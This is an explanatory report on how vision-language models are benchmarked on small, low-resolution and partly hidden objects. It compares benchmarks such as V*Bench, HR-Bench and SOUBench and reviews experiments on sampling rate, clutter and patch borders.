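# Testing vision-language models on small, low-resolution and partly hidden objects

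## What does it mean to test a vision-language model on objects that are hard to see?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model that takes both images and text as input. Many VLMs answer questions about a picture in ordinary language, and their answers tend to get worse when the object they are asked about is small, blurred or partly covered. Researchers measure this decline using test images where the object is hard to see for a known reason.

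*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph in which a bird takes up little of the frame. The researchers asked BLIP-2, a VLM from 2023, what type of bird it was, and BLIP-2 answered "white". A person who enlarges the photograph can tell that the bird is an egret. The researchers then cropped the image more and more tightly around the bird and repeated the question, and the probability that BLIP-2 gave to "egret" rose until it became the answer. The wording of the question never changed, so the first answer resulted from too little of the bird's detail reaching the model rather than from a misunderstanding of "type".

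### From the image file to the answer

VLMs come in two kinds. A contrastive model scores how well an image matches a text, but doesn't write a reply. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP (2021). One of its networks turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for the text, and the score depends on how closely the two vectors align. A multimodal language model joins an image encoder, the network that turns pixels into vectors, to a language model that takes those vectors and a question as input and writes a reply. BLIP-2 and the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models are of this kind. Many multimodal language models took their image encoder directly from CLIP and so inherited its limits.

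Before a model processes an image, software shrinks it if it exceeds the model's pixel budget, the largest number of pixels the model accepts. Older models resized every image to one fixed size, such as 224 pixels a side for Kosmos-2 and 336 for LLaVA-1.5 (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026, *The Last Visible Pixel*). *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) identified this low resolution, inherited from CLIP's training, as a major bottleneck.

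Newer models adapt to the size and shape of the image, but their size limits still differ widely. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) compares the rules of several services. Recent Claude models shrink an image until its long side measures at most 2,576 pixels and the whole image fits into 4,784 squares of 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI's default setting keeps images at full size but rejects any that need more than 30,000 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. If a car is 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, Claude receives it about 6 pixels wide, while OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph. Someone who doesn't know these rules and gets a wrong answer about the car's colour cannot tell whether the model or the shrinking caused the error.

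The image encoder cuts what remains of the image into patches, often squares of 14 or 16 pixels a side, and turns each patch into a vector. It also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of wing includes information about the patches around it. In CLIP, the encoder then condenses the whole image into a single vector, which CLIP compares with the text.

A multimodal language model represents an image as many vectors. The Qwen models studied in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) merge each block of two by two patches into one visual token, the unit that the language model receives, so each token covers a square of 28 or 32 pixels a side. BLIP-2 compresses every image into the same number of tokens. A small network, often called a projector, converts the vectors into the form that the language model takes as input. The language model then reads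 the visual tokens followed by the question, and writes its answer piece by piece. Those tokens are its only visual information unless the surrounding system lets it crop the image and start again.

Anyone who builds a test has to keep track of both the source file and the exact grid of pixels that the encoder receives. An object's size in the file can be a poor guide to its size in the grid. Ge and colleagues distinguish between the two and reconstruct the grid from each model's own software.

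### Small, coarse or covered

An object can be hard to see because it is small in the frame, because the image has low resolution, or because something is in front of it. Tests often group these conditions together, although each removes different visual information.

An object that is small in the frame may still be sharp in the image file. In a very large photograph, every character on a number plate across the street may be legible, but few of the model's visual tokens cover the plate and a great many cover everything else. Detail is lost only when the image exceeds the pixel budget and the software shrinks it. As Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) point out in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, a new crop from the original can then recover the detail, but enlarging the shrunken copy cannot, because interpolation adds no information about the object.

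Sampling rate is how finely the image originally recorded the object. As it falls, fine detail such as thin strokes, texture and small print disappears across the whole object, while broad shape and colour last longer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, varied sampling rate and size separately. They shrank a 300 by 300 pixel picture of a digit to 50 by 50, then enlarged it back to 300 by 300. The digit filled as much of the picture as before, but at a sixth of the sampling rate. To change only the size, they cropped the original to its central 100 by 100 pixels and enlarged that threefold, which made the digit three times as large at the same sampling rate.

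Enlarging an image can change a model's answer even when it adds no detail. In one example from Ge and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received 17 times fewer pixels than the source file held and answered a question incorrectly. The correct answer, purple, was visible in those pixels, but the model gave it only after the researchers enlarged them eightfold per side, which spread them over more visual tokens. The error therefore came from the input's small size rather than from missing detail.

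Occlusion differs from both because the occluder, the thing in front, hides whole regions of the object and leaves the rest at full detail. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss as an occlusion rate, which is the number of hidden pixels of an object divided by the number it would cover if nothing hid it. A sharper camera in the same spot or a closer crop would not help, because the image doesn't contain the missing part. One of the paper's questions is how many tyres a partly covered truck has, with 5, 6, 10 and 12 as the options. The correct answer is 12, and reaching it requires amodal completion, which means inferring the hidden part of an object from the visible part and the scene.

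Ordinary photographs often combine small size, low resolution and partial occlusion. A cyclist far down a road is small and low-resolution, and may well be half hidden behind a parked car. If a model gives a wrong answer about that cyclist, it is hard to tell what caused the error.

### Robustness and a score on a hard test

Robustness is how little a model's accuracy falls when the viewing condition changes but the object and the question stay the same. This differs from the model's score on a set of difficult images.

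In an invented example, model A answers 90 per cent of questions correctly when the objects are in clear view, and model B answers 70 per cent. When a researcher shrinks the same objects and repeats the questions, A drops to 60 per cent and B to 65. A benchmark made up only of the shrunken versions would rank B five points above A, but it would not show that A had lost 30 points and B only 5. B is much more robust by the definition above, yet a user whose cameras always deliver close-ups should still choose A. Robustness alone does not make a model good, since a model that picks its answers at random loses no accuracy when the view gets worse.

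Some researchers therefore report both quantities. *Res-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that varies the resolution of the input, gives average accuracy alongside three measures of robustness. In their experiments with digits, Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between a model's best and worst results as one condition varies. An average alone would not show the weakness they found in Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model, which read numbers almost perfectly at most positions in the image but scored 58 points lower at its worst position than at its best.

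The requirement that the object stay the same is easy to break, because small and large objects in found photographs differ in much more than size. In GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the same researchers counted an average of 19.2 other objects around the smallest fifth of targets and 14.6 around the largest fifth, and the clutter itself seemed to affect accuracy. Changing the question also distorts a comparison. Li and colleagues drew targets between 4 and 48 pixels in size and asked models to name them and to count or order them. Naming accuracy levelled off at about 12 pixels, while mistakes in counting and ordering persisted at larger sizes. A test that pairs easy questions with large objects and counting questions with small ones would show a fall in accuracy that size did not cause.

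### Test formats and what luck can score

Multiple choice is the most common format. Random guessing averages 25 per cent on questions with four options and 50 per cent on questions with two, and many benchmarks mix both kinds. V\*Bench, which Wu and Xie built from 191 high-resolution photographs, has 115 questions about attributes such as colour and material and 76 about the relative position of two objects. Wu and Xie put random guessing at 26.73 per cent on attributes, 50 on positions and 35.99 overall, against 98.95 for people. In 2023 the model LLaVA scored 35.59, no better than guessing. Later models have scored much higher, and Ge and colleagues measured 79 to 84 per cent for two open Qwen models that received the images at native resolution. O-Bench, the occlusion benchmark of Liu and colleagues, averages scores from two tasks with two options and three with four, so random guessing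 would average 35 per cent. Three volunteers averaged 89.6.

Results also depend on how "I cannot tell" is scored. Vohra and Xu added this option to every question and counted it as wrong. When a detail has vanished, accuracy alone makes the more honest model look worse, because a model that chooses "I cannot tell" scores zero on the question, while one that guesses at random among the four other answers is right a quarter of the time.

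Counting questions have no fixed chance level. If most images in a set hold three targets, a model that always replies "three" will do well, so the accuracy of that constant reply is a sensible baseline. A model can also reach the correct total by accident, if it misses two objects and invents two others. Shi and colleagues guard against this by asking for the centre of every instance along with the count. They score recall, the share of true objects that the model located, and precision, the share of its reported points that were right. Scattering points over the image may raise recall, but it lowers precision.

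In a free-text test the model writes its own answer, which can make a lucky guess very unlikely. Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes using a set of 22 characters, so a blind guess had about a one in five million chance of getting a whole code right. The language prior, meaning what a model can guess from the question alone, helps more with questions about real scenes. For example, "red" is a good guess for the colour of a fire engine even when nobody can make it out. The score also depends on the marking rule. Some models did worse when Zhang and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer than when the reply only had to contain it, because those models did not keep to the expected format.

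Researchers usually test contrastive models, which don't generate text, with zero-shot classification. They give the model a list of labels, with no training examples for them, and take the label whose text best matches the image as its answer. If the labels are equally common, random guessing is right 1 per cent of the time with 100 labels and 0.1 per cent with 1,000.

These floors change the meaning of a fall in accuracy. Suppose that a model can work out the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, where chance is *c*. Its accuracy is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives *k* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Applied to the invented models A and B, whose accuracies fall from 90 to 60 per cent and from 70 to 65, the formula gives these values of *k*:

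| Format | Chance | A, clear view | A, hard view | B, clear view | B, hard view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, unguessable | about 0% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Four options | 25% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Two options | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

A's 30-point drop means that it has lost a third of the answers it could work out if the questions need free-text answers that can't be guessed, but three quarters of them if each question has two options. The correction is rough, because real models do not guess evenly. On O-Bench's two-option question of whether an object is partly covered, one version of DeepSeek-VL2 scored 38.5 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, and Liu and colleagues found that many models are biased towards answering "no".

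## How are small and low-resolution objects chosen as test cases?

Researchers use different rules to choose hard-to-see objects for a benchmark. Some limit the number of pixels an object may cover, while others limit its share of the image, require very large images, or ask people to pick out objects that are easy to overlook. The same object often qualifies under one rule but not another, so two benchmarks of "small objects" can test quite different things.

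### What counts as small

The best-known limit on absolute size comes from COCO, a 2014 dataset of everyday scenes used to train and test object detectors. By COCO's definition, an object is small if it covers at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32-pixel square. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?*, adopted this limit for their benchmark, SOUBench. Wu and Xie used a stricter limit when they made training data for their own model. To get objects too small for CLIP's image encoder to capture, they chose those whose bounding box (the upright rectangle that just encloses an object) was smaller than 20 by 20 pixels. When a photograph 640 pixels wide is resized to fit the encoder's 224-pixel input, such an object ends up less than 7 pixels across, which is under half the width of one patch.

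Researchers usually measure an object's relative size by dividing the area of its bounding box by the area of the image. There is no agreed limit below which an object counts as small. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) reports a mean of 3.05 per cent for the targets in its benchmark and calls them predominantly tiny. *RefBench-PRO* (2025) also claims to emphasise small targets, but its targets average 10 per cent of the image. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of visual search, 297 of 300 targets cover at most 1 per cent of the image.

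An object that fills a tiny share of an image can still cover many pixels. In a photograph of 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, 3.05 per cent is about 108,000 pixels, more than 100 times COCO's limit for small objects. Bounding boxes also overstate the size of thin objects. If a broom with a handle 10 pixels thick lies diagonally across a box of 200 by 200 pixels, the box covers 40,000 pixels but the broom covers fewer than 3,000.

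The rules can give different results for the same object. In an invented example, a photograph of a station hall measures 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, and a wall clock in it measures 160 by 160. The table compares the clock across four altered copies of the photograph.

| Version | Image size | Clock's size | Clock's area | Within COCO's limit? | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,000 × 6,000 | 160 × 160 | 25,600 | No | 0.05% |
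| Original, cropped around the clock | 4,000 × 3,000 | 160 × 160 | 25,600 | No | 0.21% |
| Original, cropped tightly | 400 × 300 | 160 × 160 | 25,600 | No | 21% |
| Original, shrunk | 1,000 × 750 | 20 × 20 | 400 | Yes | 0.05% |
| Shrunk copy, cropped tightly | 80 × 60 | 20 × 20 | 400 | Yes | 8.3% |

In the original image, the clock is tiny relative to the whole picture but 25 times too large to meet COCO's definition of a small object. In the last row, it meets that definition even though it fills a good part of the picture. Cropping changes only the clock's share of the image. Shrinking the image keeps that share the same but reduces the number of pixels in the clock, so the numerals on its face are lost.

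A rule based on image resolution would admit the original to a benchmark of 8K images (roughly 8,000 pixels wide) and the first crop to a 4K benchmark, even if the question were about the roof of the hall, which might fill half the frame. Researchers use such images because most benchmarks contain nothing like them. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, found an average resolution of 530 by 518 pixels across 21 common benchmarks. At that size, an object covering 0.05 per cent of the image is about 12 pixels across.

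A person picking inconspicuous objects would look for low contrast, clutter or an unlikely position. These all make an object easy to miss, and no formula based on area captures them. For example, a black clock at 160 pixels is easy to find on a white wall but hard to find among forty round signs.

### V\*Bench: targets that people chose

Wu and Xie took their 191 images from SA-1B, a large photograph collection made for training segmentation models. The images average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. Human annotators selected them and wrote the questions so that a model could not easily guess the answer without locating the object. One question asks for the colour of a clock, with green, black, red and yellow as options. Another asks whether a broom is to the left or right of a folded chair.

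Wu and Xie set no limit on the size of a target in V\*Bench. Many targets are small in the frame because the images are large and the annotators looked for details that an encoder with a fixed, low resolution could overlook. A second team following the same instructions might choose larger or more crowded objects. A researcher who wants to plot accuracy against size has to measure the targets, because the selection rule doesn't specify how small they are.

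People got only two questions wrong, both on attributes. The best commercial system at launch, OpenAI's GPT-4V, scored 51.30 per cent on attributes and 60.52 per cent on relative position. Corrected for guessing, these scores suggest that GPT-4V worked out roughly a third of the attributes and a fifth of the positions, so it was better at attributes despite the lower raw score.

The benchmark's launch results, from 2023, also suggest that the image encoder affects scores. LLaVA-1.5 scored 43.47 per cent on attributes, against 23.47 for the original LLaVA, while its score on positions rose by less than 3 points. Wu and Xie credit part of the gain to a new image encoder trained at 336 pixels a side, though the two models differ in other ways. Their own system, SEAL, which searches the image for the target and crops it before answering, scored 75.39 per cent overall. *InSight-o3* (Li, Yao and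 colleagues, 2025) later reported 80.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without an added search system.

### HR-Bench: very large images

Wang and colleagues built HR-Bench from 200 images of about 8K resolution, which they took from the internet and the DIV8K dataset. Half of the questions are about a single object's features, such as its colour, its material or the text on it. The other half, which they call cross-instance questions, involve several objects or regions. To answer these, the model has to work out where one object lies relative to another, or read a chart or a map.

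People first drew boxes around objects in the images. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then generated questions and answers from the cropped boxes, and human experts removed any that were wrong or ambiguous. This procedure favours details that GPT-4o could describe from a close-up. It suits a test of whether models can still read those details in the full image, but it may leave out details that GPT-4o missed even in the crop.

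HR-Bench also has a 4K version, which Wang and colleagues made by cropping each 8K image around the objects in the question, not by shrinking the whole image as the name might suggest. According to *FOCUS* (2025), the 8K images average 7,431 by 5,358 pixels and the 4K images 4,024 by 3,503. An object of 200 by 200 pixels stays the same size in the crop, but its share of the image grows from 0.10 to 0.28 per cent because the image loses almost two thirds of its area. Shrinking the image to the same width would have kept the share at 0.10 per cent and reduced the object to about 108 pixels a side.

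The crop still affects how much of the object a model receives. If a model shrinks every image until its longer side is 336 pixels, the 200-pixel object becomes about 9 pixels wide in the 8K image and 17 pixels wide in the 4K one. With 14-pixel patches, the object spans part of one patch in the 8K image and slightly more than one in the 4K image. A model with a large enough pixel budget would receive the same 200 pixels both times, so the crop would help only by leaving less of the scene to search.

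These are some of the launch scores:

| | Single object, 8K | Single object, 4K | Cross-instance, 8K | Cross-instance, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0 | 90.0 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| InternVL2 (76B) | 69.0 | 82.0 | 53.8 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.2 | 76.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

All three models did better on single objects after the crop, by 8 to 13 points, but on the cross-instance questions it made almost no difference to Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Some of those questions also require outside knowledge. For example, a map question may ask whether two marked points lie in the same country, and a model that sees both points perfectly still needs to know some geography to answer.

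People averaged 86.8 per cent on the 8K images and 82.0 on the 4K ones. They also lost 4 points on questions about a single object, though there is no clear reason why removing background would make those harder. The most likely explanation is ordinary variation between volunteers or sessions. If so, the human score could easily be several points off.

Wang and colleagues also cropped the images to a range of sizes around the same objects and tested four models on them. All four models became less accurate as the crop widened. The researchers attribute this to the detail lost when software shrinks a larger image to the model's input size. That explanation fits the arithmetic above, but a wider crop also brings in more objects that a model could mistake for the target, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

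Wang and colleagues also asked several models the questions without the images, to check whether the answers could be guessed. The images added 22.4 points to InternVL-1.5's score, raising it from about 35 per cent to 57.9. Yi-VL-34B also scored about 35 per cent without the images, and only 39.0 with them. Chance is 25 per cent, so the wording of the questions and options gives away part of the answer. Much of Yi-VL-34B's score therefore has little to do with seeing small objects.

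### SOUBench: a fixed limit and automatic questions

Han and colleagues describe small-object understanding in multimodal language models as unexplored, but this claim overlooks V\*Bench and HR-Bench. Their benchmark does differ from both by setting a strict limit on absolute object size and including far more questions. They took 3,034 images from five object-detection datasets, one of driving scenes, three of aerial views and one of underwater photographs. Annotators had already drawn and labelled boxes around the objects in these datasets. A program kept the objects of at most 1,024 pixels and wrote six questions for each image, 18,204 in all. Four students checked the results.

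Each question has four options and belongs to one of six tasks. The tasks are listing the categories of small objects in the image, counting all the small objects, naming the category of one object, choosing the box that locates an object, counting the objects in a given category, and naming the category of an object at the edge of the group, such as the topmost one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, scored highest of 15 models with 58.97 per cent, just ahead of the open model InternVL3.5-14B with 58.65 per cent, while people scored 82.50 per cent.

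That average combines very different results. In the driving scenes, accuracy by task was as follows:

| Task | People | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the categories | 76.19 | 44.78 | 43.10 | 45.06 |
| Count all small objects | 76.19 | 61.94 | 65.67 | 61.01 |
| Name one object's category | 90.48 | 61.10 | 49.53 | 71.74 |
| Locate an object | 100 | 46.08 | 24.91 | 87.13 |
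| Count one category | 80.95 | 86.75 | 81.72 | 69.78 |
| Identify the outermost object | 85.71 | 66.32 | 61.10 | 57.56 |
| Average | 84.92 | 61.16 | 54.34 | 65.38 |

GPT-5.2 beat people by 6 points at counting the objects of one category, even though it trailed them by 29 points at naming an object. The human scores are all multiples of one twenty-first, so they probably rest on 21 answers per task, which would make the 6-point lead equal to about one answer. The options may also have made counting easier, because the program drew wrong answers at random from the range of counts in the whole dataset. If a street holds 4 cars and the other options are 19, 37 and 52, a rough impression of the scene is enough. How often the options were that far apart would depend on the dataset, but something other than sharp vision seems to have helped. In the underwater images, the version of InternVL3.5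 with 1 billion parameters counted all small objects correctly 67.61 per cent of the time, compared with 61.27 per cent for the version with 14 billion.

The other counting task has a different flaw. Han and colleagues put the definition of a small object into the prompt, so the model must count only objects of up to 1,024 pixels. In a street with two vans, one of 31 by 31 pixels and one of 33 by 33, it should count only the first. A model can recognise both vans and still give the wrong total, because it has no way to measure areas in the original file, especially after software has resized the image. People also find this hard, scoring only 76.19 per cent in the driving scenes and 50 per cent in one of the aerial datasets.

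Even without these flaws, SOUBench's average would be hard to interpret because it combines counting with recognition. *The Last Visible Pixel* found counting errors at sizes where naming was no longer the problem. A low average on SOUBench could therefore mean that a model cannot make out the objects, or that it makes them out but miscounts them.

The strangest results are for location. In the driving scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 87.13 per cent, while the newer and larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 24.91 per cent, which is chance level. The gap seems more likely to come from how the models express positions than from the larger model having much worse vision. If the options give coordinates in pixels and a model has learned to express positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, it will misread the options however clearly it detects the object.

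Results from AI-TOD, one of the aerial datasets, fit this explanation. All of its images measure 800 by 800 pixels, so the two scales are nearly the same. QianFan-VL-8B rose from 24.91 per cent on driving locations to 87.07 on AI-TOD, and MiniCPM-V-4.5 rose from 34.79 to 86.34. Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell to 49.27, however, so coordinates can't fully explain the results. Han and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but it matters for the ranking because Qwen2.5-VL-3B leads GPT-5.2 by 4 points on the six driving tasks and trails it by 3 when location is left out.

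Han and colleagues found no underwater dataset of small objects, so they took one with larger objects and shrank the images until enough objects fell below the limit. Shrinking an image lowers the sampling rate but doesn't change each object's share of the image. A fish of 1,024 pixels covers 1.7 per cent of the smallest underwater image (260 by 233 pixels), whereas a vehicle of the same size covers 0.008 per cent of the largest aerial image (4,731 by 2,789 pixels). The underwater questions therefore mainly test recognition at low resolution, while the aerial ones also test search in a very large scene.

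The best underwater score was 63.73 per cent and the best aerial score was 58.55 per cent. Han and colleagues attribute the weaker aerial results to the objects occupying very few pixels. But the same upper limit on pixels applies in every scene, so this explanation works only if the aerial objects fall further below the limit than the underwater ones, and the per-task scores don't show whether they do. The aerial objects' smaller share of the image explains the results at least as well.

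Finally, Han and colleagues tried to correct the weakness by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B on 11,226 further examples. They report gains of 1.71 points on driving scenes, 1.17 on aerial scenes and 1.27 on underwater scenes. The aerial figure is the best of three aerial datasets; the other two gained 1.03 and 0.77 points. The training texts describe an image's small objects and give their total number, yet accuracy at counting all small objects fell on three of the five datasets. Evidently, either lack of practice with such scenes is not the main obstacle for this model, or descriptions of this kind are a poor way to provide that practice. Han and colleagues also trained on one kind of scene and tested on another. They infer a general skill at seeing small objects from the resulting gains of 0.22 to 0.57 points, which are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

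### Objects that the rules leave out

All of these benchmarks depend on someone having seen the object first. SOUBench takes its correct answers from the labels in its source datasets, so they leave out any object that the original annotators missed. Suppose the annotators labelled the cars at a distant junction but overlooked a traffic light above them. A model that names the light as the topmost small object is marked wrong, while one that misses it is marked right. Such errors are most likely among the smallest and faintest objects, where reliable answers matter most. The four students who checked the questions could have caught some of these errors, but only by inspecting each image more closely than the first annotators had.

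V\*Bench and HR-Bench avoid most of this trouble because people chose each target individually, but this also means they contain no objects that their annotators failed to find. The annotators who answered the questions in *VisualNeedle* could zoom and pan freely over the original image, which should allow smaller targets. Still, none of these tests can include an object that a patient person with a zoom tool can't see, so their scores can't be used to tell whether a model detects things that people miss.

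An upper limit also allows a wide range of sizes. Objects of 6 by 6 and 32 by 32 pixels both satisfy COCO's definition, although the second has 28 times the area. A model that correctly answers 60 per cent of the questions about objects below the limit might recognise nearly everything above 20 pixels a side and nothing smaller, or it might fail equally often at every size.

Some researchers also select questions by how models answer them. Wu and Xie collected 17 extra questions that GPT-4V had failed and their own system had answered correctly, and kept these apart from the 191 in the main set. Li, Yao and colleagues tested their candidate questions on three strong models and dropped every question that all three had solved. This filtering keeps a benchmark difficult, but it removes the small objects that current models can recognize. Scores on the remaining questions are therefore a poor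 guide to how often a model would fail on small objects in general.

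## How does accuracy change as an object gets smaller or blurrier?

A benchmark that sets only an upper limit on object size gives one score for all objects below that limit, so it can't show where accuracy starts to fall. To find that point, researchers measure accuracy at a series of object sizes or sampling rates. Some sort existing photographs by the size of the target, while others draw their own test images so that they can change one property and keep the rest fixed.

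### Photographs sorted by target size

In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of questions about photographs, GQA and TextVQA, the second of which asks about writing in the scene. They split each set into five equal groups by the share of the image that the target covers, and all seven models did worse on small targets. BLIP-2's accuracy differed by 16.71 points across the groups in GQA and by 21.83 points in TextVQA. The commercial models of the time had smaller gaps. GPT-4V's were 7.32 points in GQA and 9.05 in TextVQA, and those of Google's Gemini Pro Vision were 6.39 and 3.31.

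"Small" means something different in each set. The table gives the area of the target's bounding box after every image is resized to 224 by 224 pixels, BLIP-2's input size. The last column gives the average number of other pieces of text in the TextVQA images.

| Group | GQA target (pixels) | TextVQA target (pixels) | Other text in TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 100–1,409 | 26–80 | 14.9 |
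| Second | 1,409–5,043 | 80–143 | 13.8 |
| Third | 5,045–11,967 | 143–296 | 13.1 |
| Fourth | 11,971–24,571 | 296–697 | 11.7 |
| Largest fifth | 24,588–50,176 | 698–50,176 | 7.6 |

Any target in TextVQA's fourth size group would fall into GQA's smallest group. A word in TextVQA's smallest group might measure only 20 by 4 pixels in the image BLIP-2 receives. Qwen-VL-Chat, which takes images of 448 pixels a side, would receive the same word with letters 8 pixels tall, so the test is in effect different for the two models.

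Another problem with the GQA sizes is that Zhang and colleagues drew one box around all the objects a question involves. If a question compares a cup at the left edge of a table with a spoon at the right edge, the box covers most of the picture even though both objects are small. Some questions in the largest group may therefore be about small objects, which would make the effect of size look weaker than it is.

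In TextVQA, as in GQA, clutter falls as the targets grow. But when the researchers regrouped the TextVQA questions by clutter instead of size, they found no clear relation with accuracy, so clutter is a poor explanation for BLIP-2's 21.83 points on TextVQA. Size and sampling rate remain possible explanations, but photographs cannot separate their effects because a word that covers fewer pixels also has coarser letters.

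### Digits with one property changed at a time

To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues drew numbers in Arial on a white background and asked five open models, "What is the number on the image?" They used 500 random numbers each of three, five and seven digits. For the sampling-rate experiment, they shrank the text to a font size between 2 and 20, in steps of 2, then enlarged it to a fixed final size.

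Scores rose steeply between font sizes 4 and 8 and then levelled off. The threshold was about the same for all five models and all three lengths of number, even though some models read much better than others overall. This suggests that the limit lies in the image. Arial digits are about 0.7 of the font size tall, so the threshold of 8 corresponds to digits about 6 pixels tall. At font size 4, a digit is roughly 3 pixels tall and 2 wide, and six grey values are too few to tell a 3 from an 8 reliably. In an informal check, Zhang and colleagues also found text below size 8 hard to read themselves.

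The scoring rule affects the shape of this curve. The researchers gave partial credit, scoring each answer as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the answer and the true number. A model that reads 5934549 as 593459 scores 12/13, or 92 per cent, but would score zero under an exact-match rule. Partial credit makes the curve rise earlier and more gently, particularly for long numbers, because a model can get most of the digits right well before it gets them all.

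For the size experiment, the researchers kept the sampling rate at 8 and enlarged the text by factors of 1 to 5.5, in steps of 0.5. Enlarging the text would not help a model limited only by blur. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP improved gradually over the whole range, while Fuyu-8B made most of its gains in the first few steps. The models improved more on longer numbers than on short ones. Larger text covers more patches, which may help the model. Zhang and colleagues enlarged targets in a similar way in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, by cropping photographs.

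Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.5 gained little. Qwen-VL-Chat already read the smallest text well. It had trained on 25 million examples of text reading, including synthetic text in 41 English and 11 Chinese fonts. The researchers take this as evidence that training can overcome the difficulty with small size. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, scored below Fuyu-8B.

### Clutter, position and patch boundaries

To test the effect of clutter, Zhang and colleagues put a three-digit number labelled "a" in the centre of an image, scattered up to nine others with different labels around it, and asked for the number assigned to "a". Every model's score fell as the number of distractors grew. At font size 12, Qwen-VL-Chat answered every question correctly however many distractors there were, but at size 8 it lost 10 points, a weakness that a test without distractors would have missed.

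Newer models still show this effect, but more weakly. Shi and colleagues kept target size fixed and increased the number of targets a model had to locate in one image. Qwen3-VL found every target when there were two but only 22 per cent when there were 96. With 96 targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 57 per cent and its successor Sonnet 5.5 found all of them, while GPT-5.4 found 85 per cent and GPT-5.6 found 99 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 ran with its default reasoning switched on, so both reasoning and better vision may have contributed to its perfect score.

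Zhang and colleagues found the 58-point gap between Qwen-VL-Chat's best and worst positions by dividing the image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and placing 100 three-digit numbers, one at a time, in the centre of each. A 448-pixel image has 256 such squares, so chance alone would put the worst a few points below the average, but it cannot explain a 58-point gap in a model that scored almost perfectly in most squares. Most of the models had trouble on the right side of the image, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP had trouble on the left as well, and Fuyu-8B did badly in the top row. The researchers suspect that text in training images usually runs from left to right near the centre, so the models saw few examples at the margins.

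*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse, with all seven models in its position comparison doing better around the edges than in the middle. Its benchmark, V2R-Bench, varies a target's position, scale, orientation and surroundings. The two basic tasks are naming an object from 90 classes and telling which of eight directions an arrow points in. Llama 3.2 11B read 35.88 per cent of arrows correctly near the edges and 27.19 per cent in the middle. The evidence is thinner for object naming. LLaVA-1.5 scored 1.89 per cent at the edges and 1.83 per cent in the middle, where random guessing would score 1.1 per cent, so position could have little effect on its accuracy.

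The two studies used different targets, and a scene's main subject may make an arrow in the middle harder to pick out, which isn't a problem for a number on a white page. Neither pattern seems to hold generally. A size experiment that always puts its target in the centre, as the digit experiments did, may therefore give a different curve from one that uses a corner.

Shifting an object by only a few pixels can change accuracy. Zhang and colleagues slid a three-digit number gradually across the image, so that it sometimes sat inside one patch and sometimes crossed the border between two. They used three digits because that is the most that fits inside one 14-pixel patch at this size. Surprisingly, four of the five models scored lowest when the number sat whole inside a patch and higher when a vertical border split it between two neighbours. The difference was about 10 points even for Qwen-VL-Chat,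 which read nearly everything. The exception was Fuyu-8B, whose patches are 30 pixels wide.

A number that straddles a patch border reaches the model as two vectors instead of one, which fits the gains from enlargement. Horizontal borders helped only LLaVA-1.5. The researchers offer two explanations. A horizontal border cuts through every digit, while a vertical one cuts through at most one. The top and bottom halves of the number are also far apart in the sequence of patches, which runs row by row.

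*Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, gives this sensitivity more prominence and says that moving an object by a few pixels can cause a "drastic decline". The sensitivity also makes curves of accuracy against size harder to interpret. Enlarging a target from 12 to 14 pixels may make it cross a new patch border, and accuracy may jump for that reason. Averaging over many small shifts in position at each size would remove most of this noise.

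### Where the curve levels off

In their 2026 benchmark, FineSightBench, Li and colleagues found that naming accuracy levels off near 12 pixels, slightly less than the width of one patch in most of the models they discuss. They drew letters, shapes and objects up to 48 pixels in size on a canvas of 448 by 448 pixels. They chose that canvas size because most open models take images of 224 to 448 pixels a side. They modelled the tasks on the Test of Visual Perceptual Skills, which psychologists use to assess people.

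Fan and colleagues report a very different threshold. In their experiments with LLaVA, accuracy fell sharply as the object shrank, until the object covered a hundredth of the image (a tenth of the width and a tenth of the height), and then stopped falling. On a 448-pixel canvas, an object that size would be about 45 pixels across, close to the largest that Li and colleagues drew.

Li and colleagues give the size above which accuracy stops rising, and Fan and colleagues give the size below which it stops falling. If both sizes were on the same curve, Fan and colleagues' would be the smaller one. It is almost four times larger, so the two studies must be describing different curves. The models differ by several generations, and choosing among 90 kinds of object takes more detail than recognising a letter.

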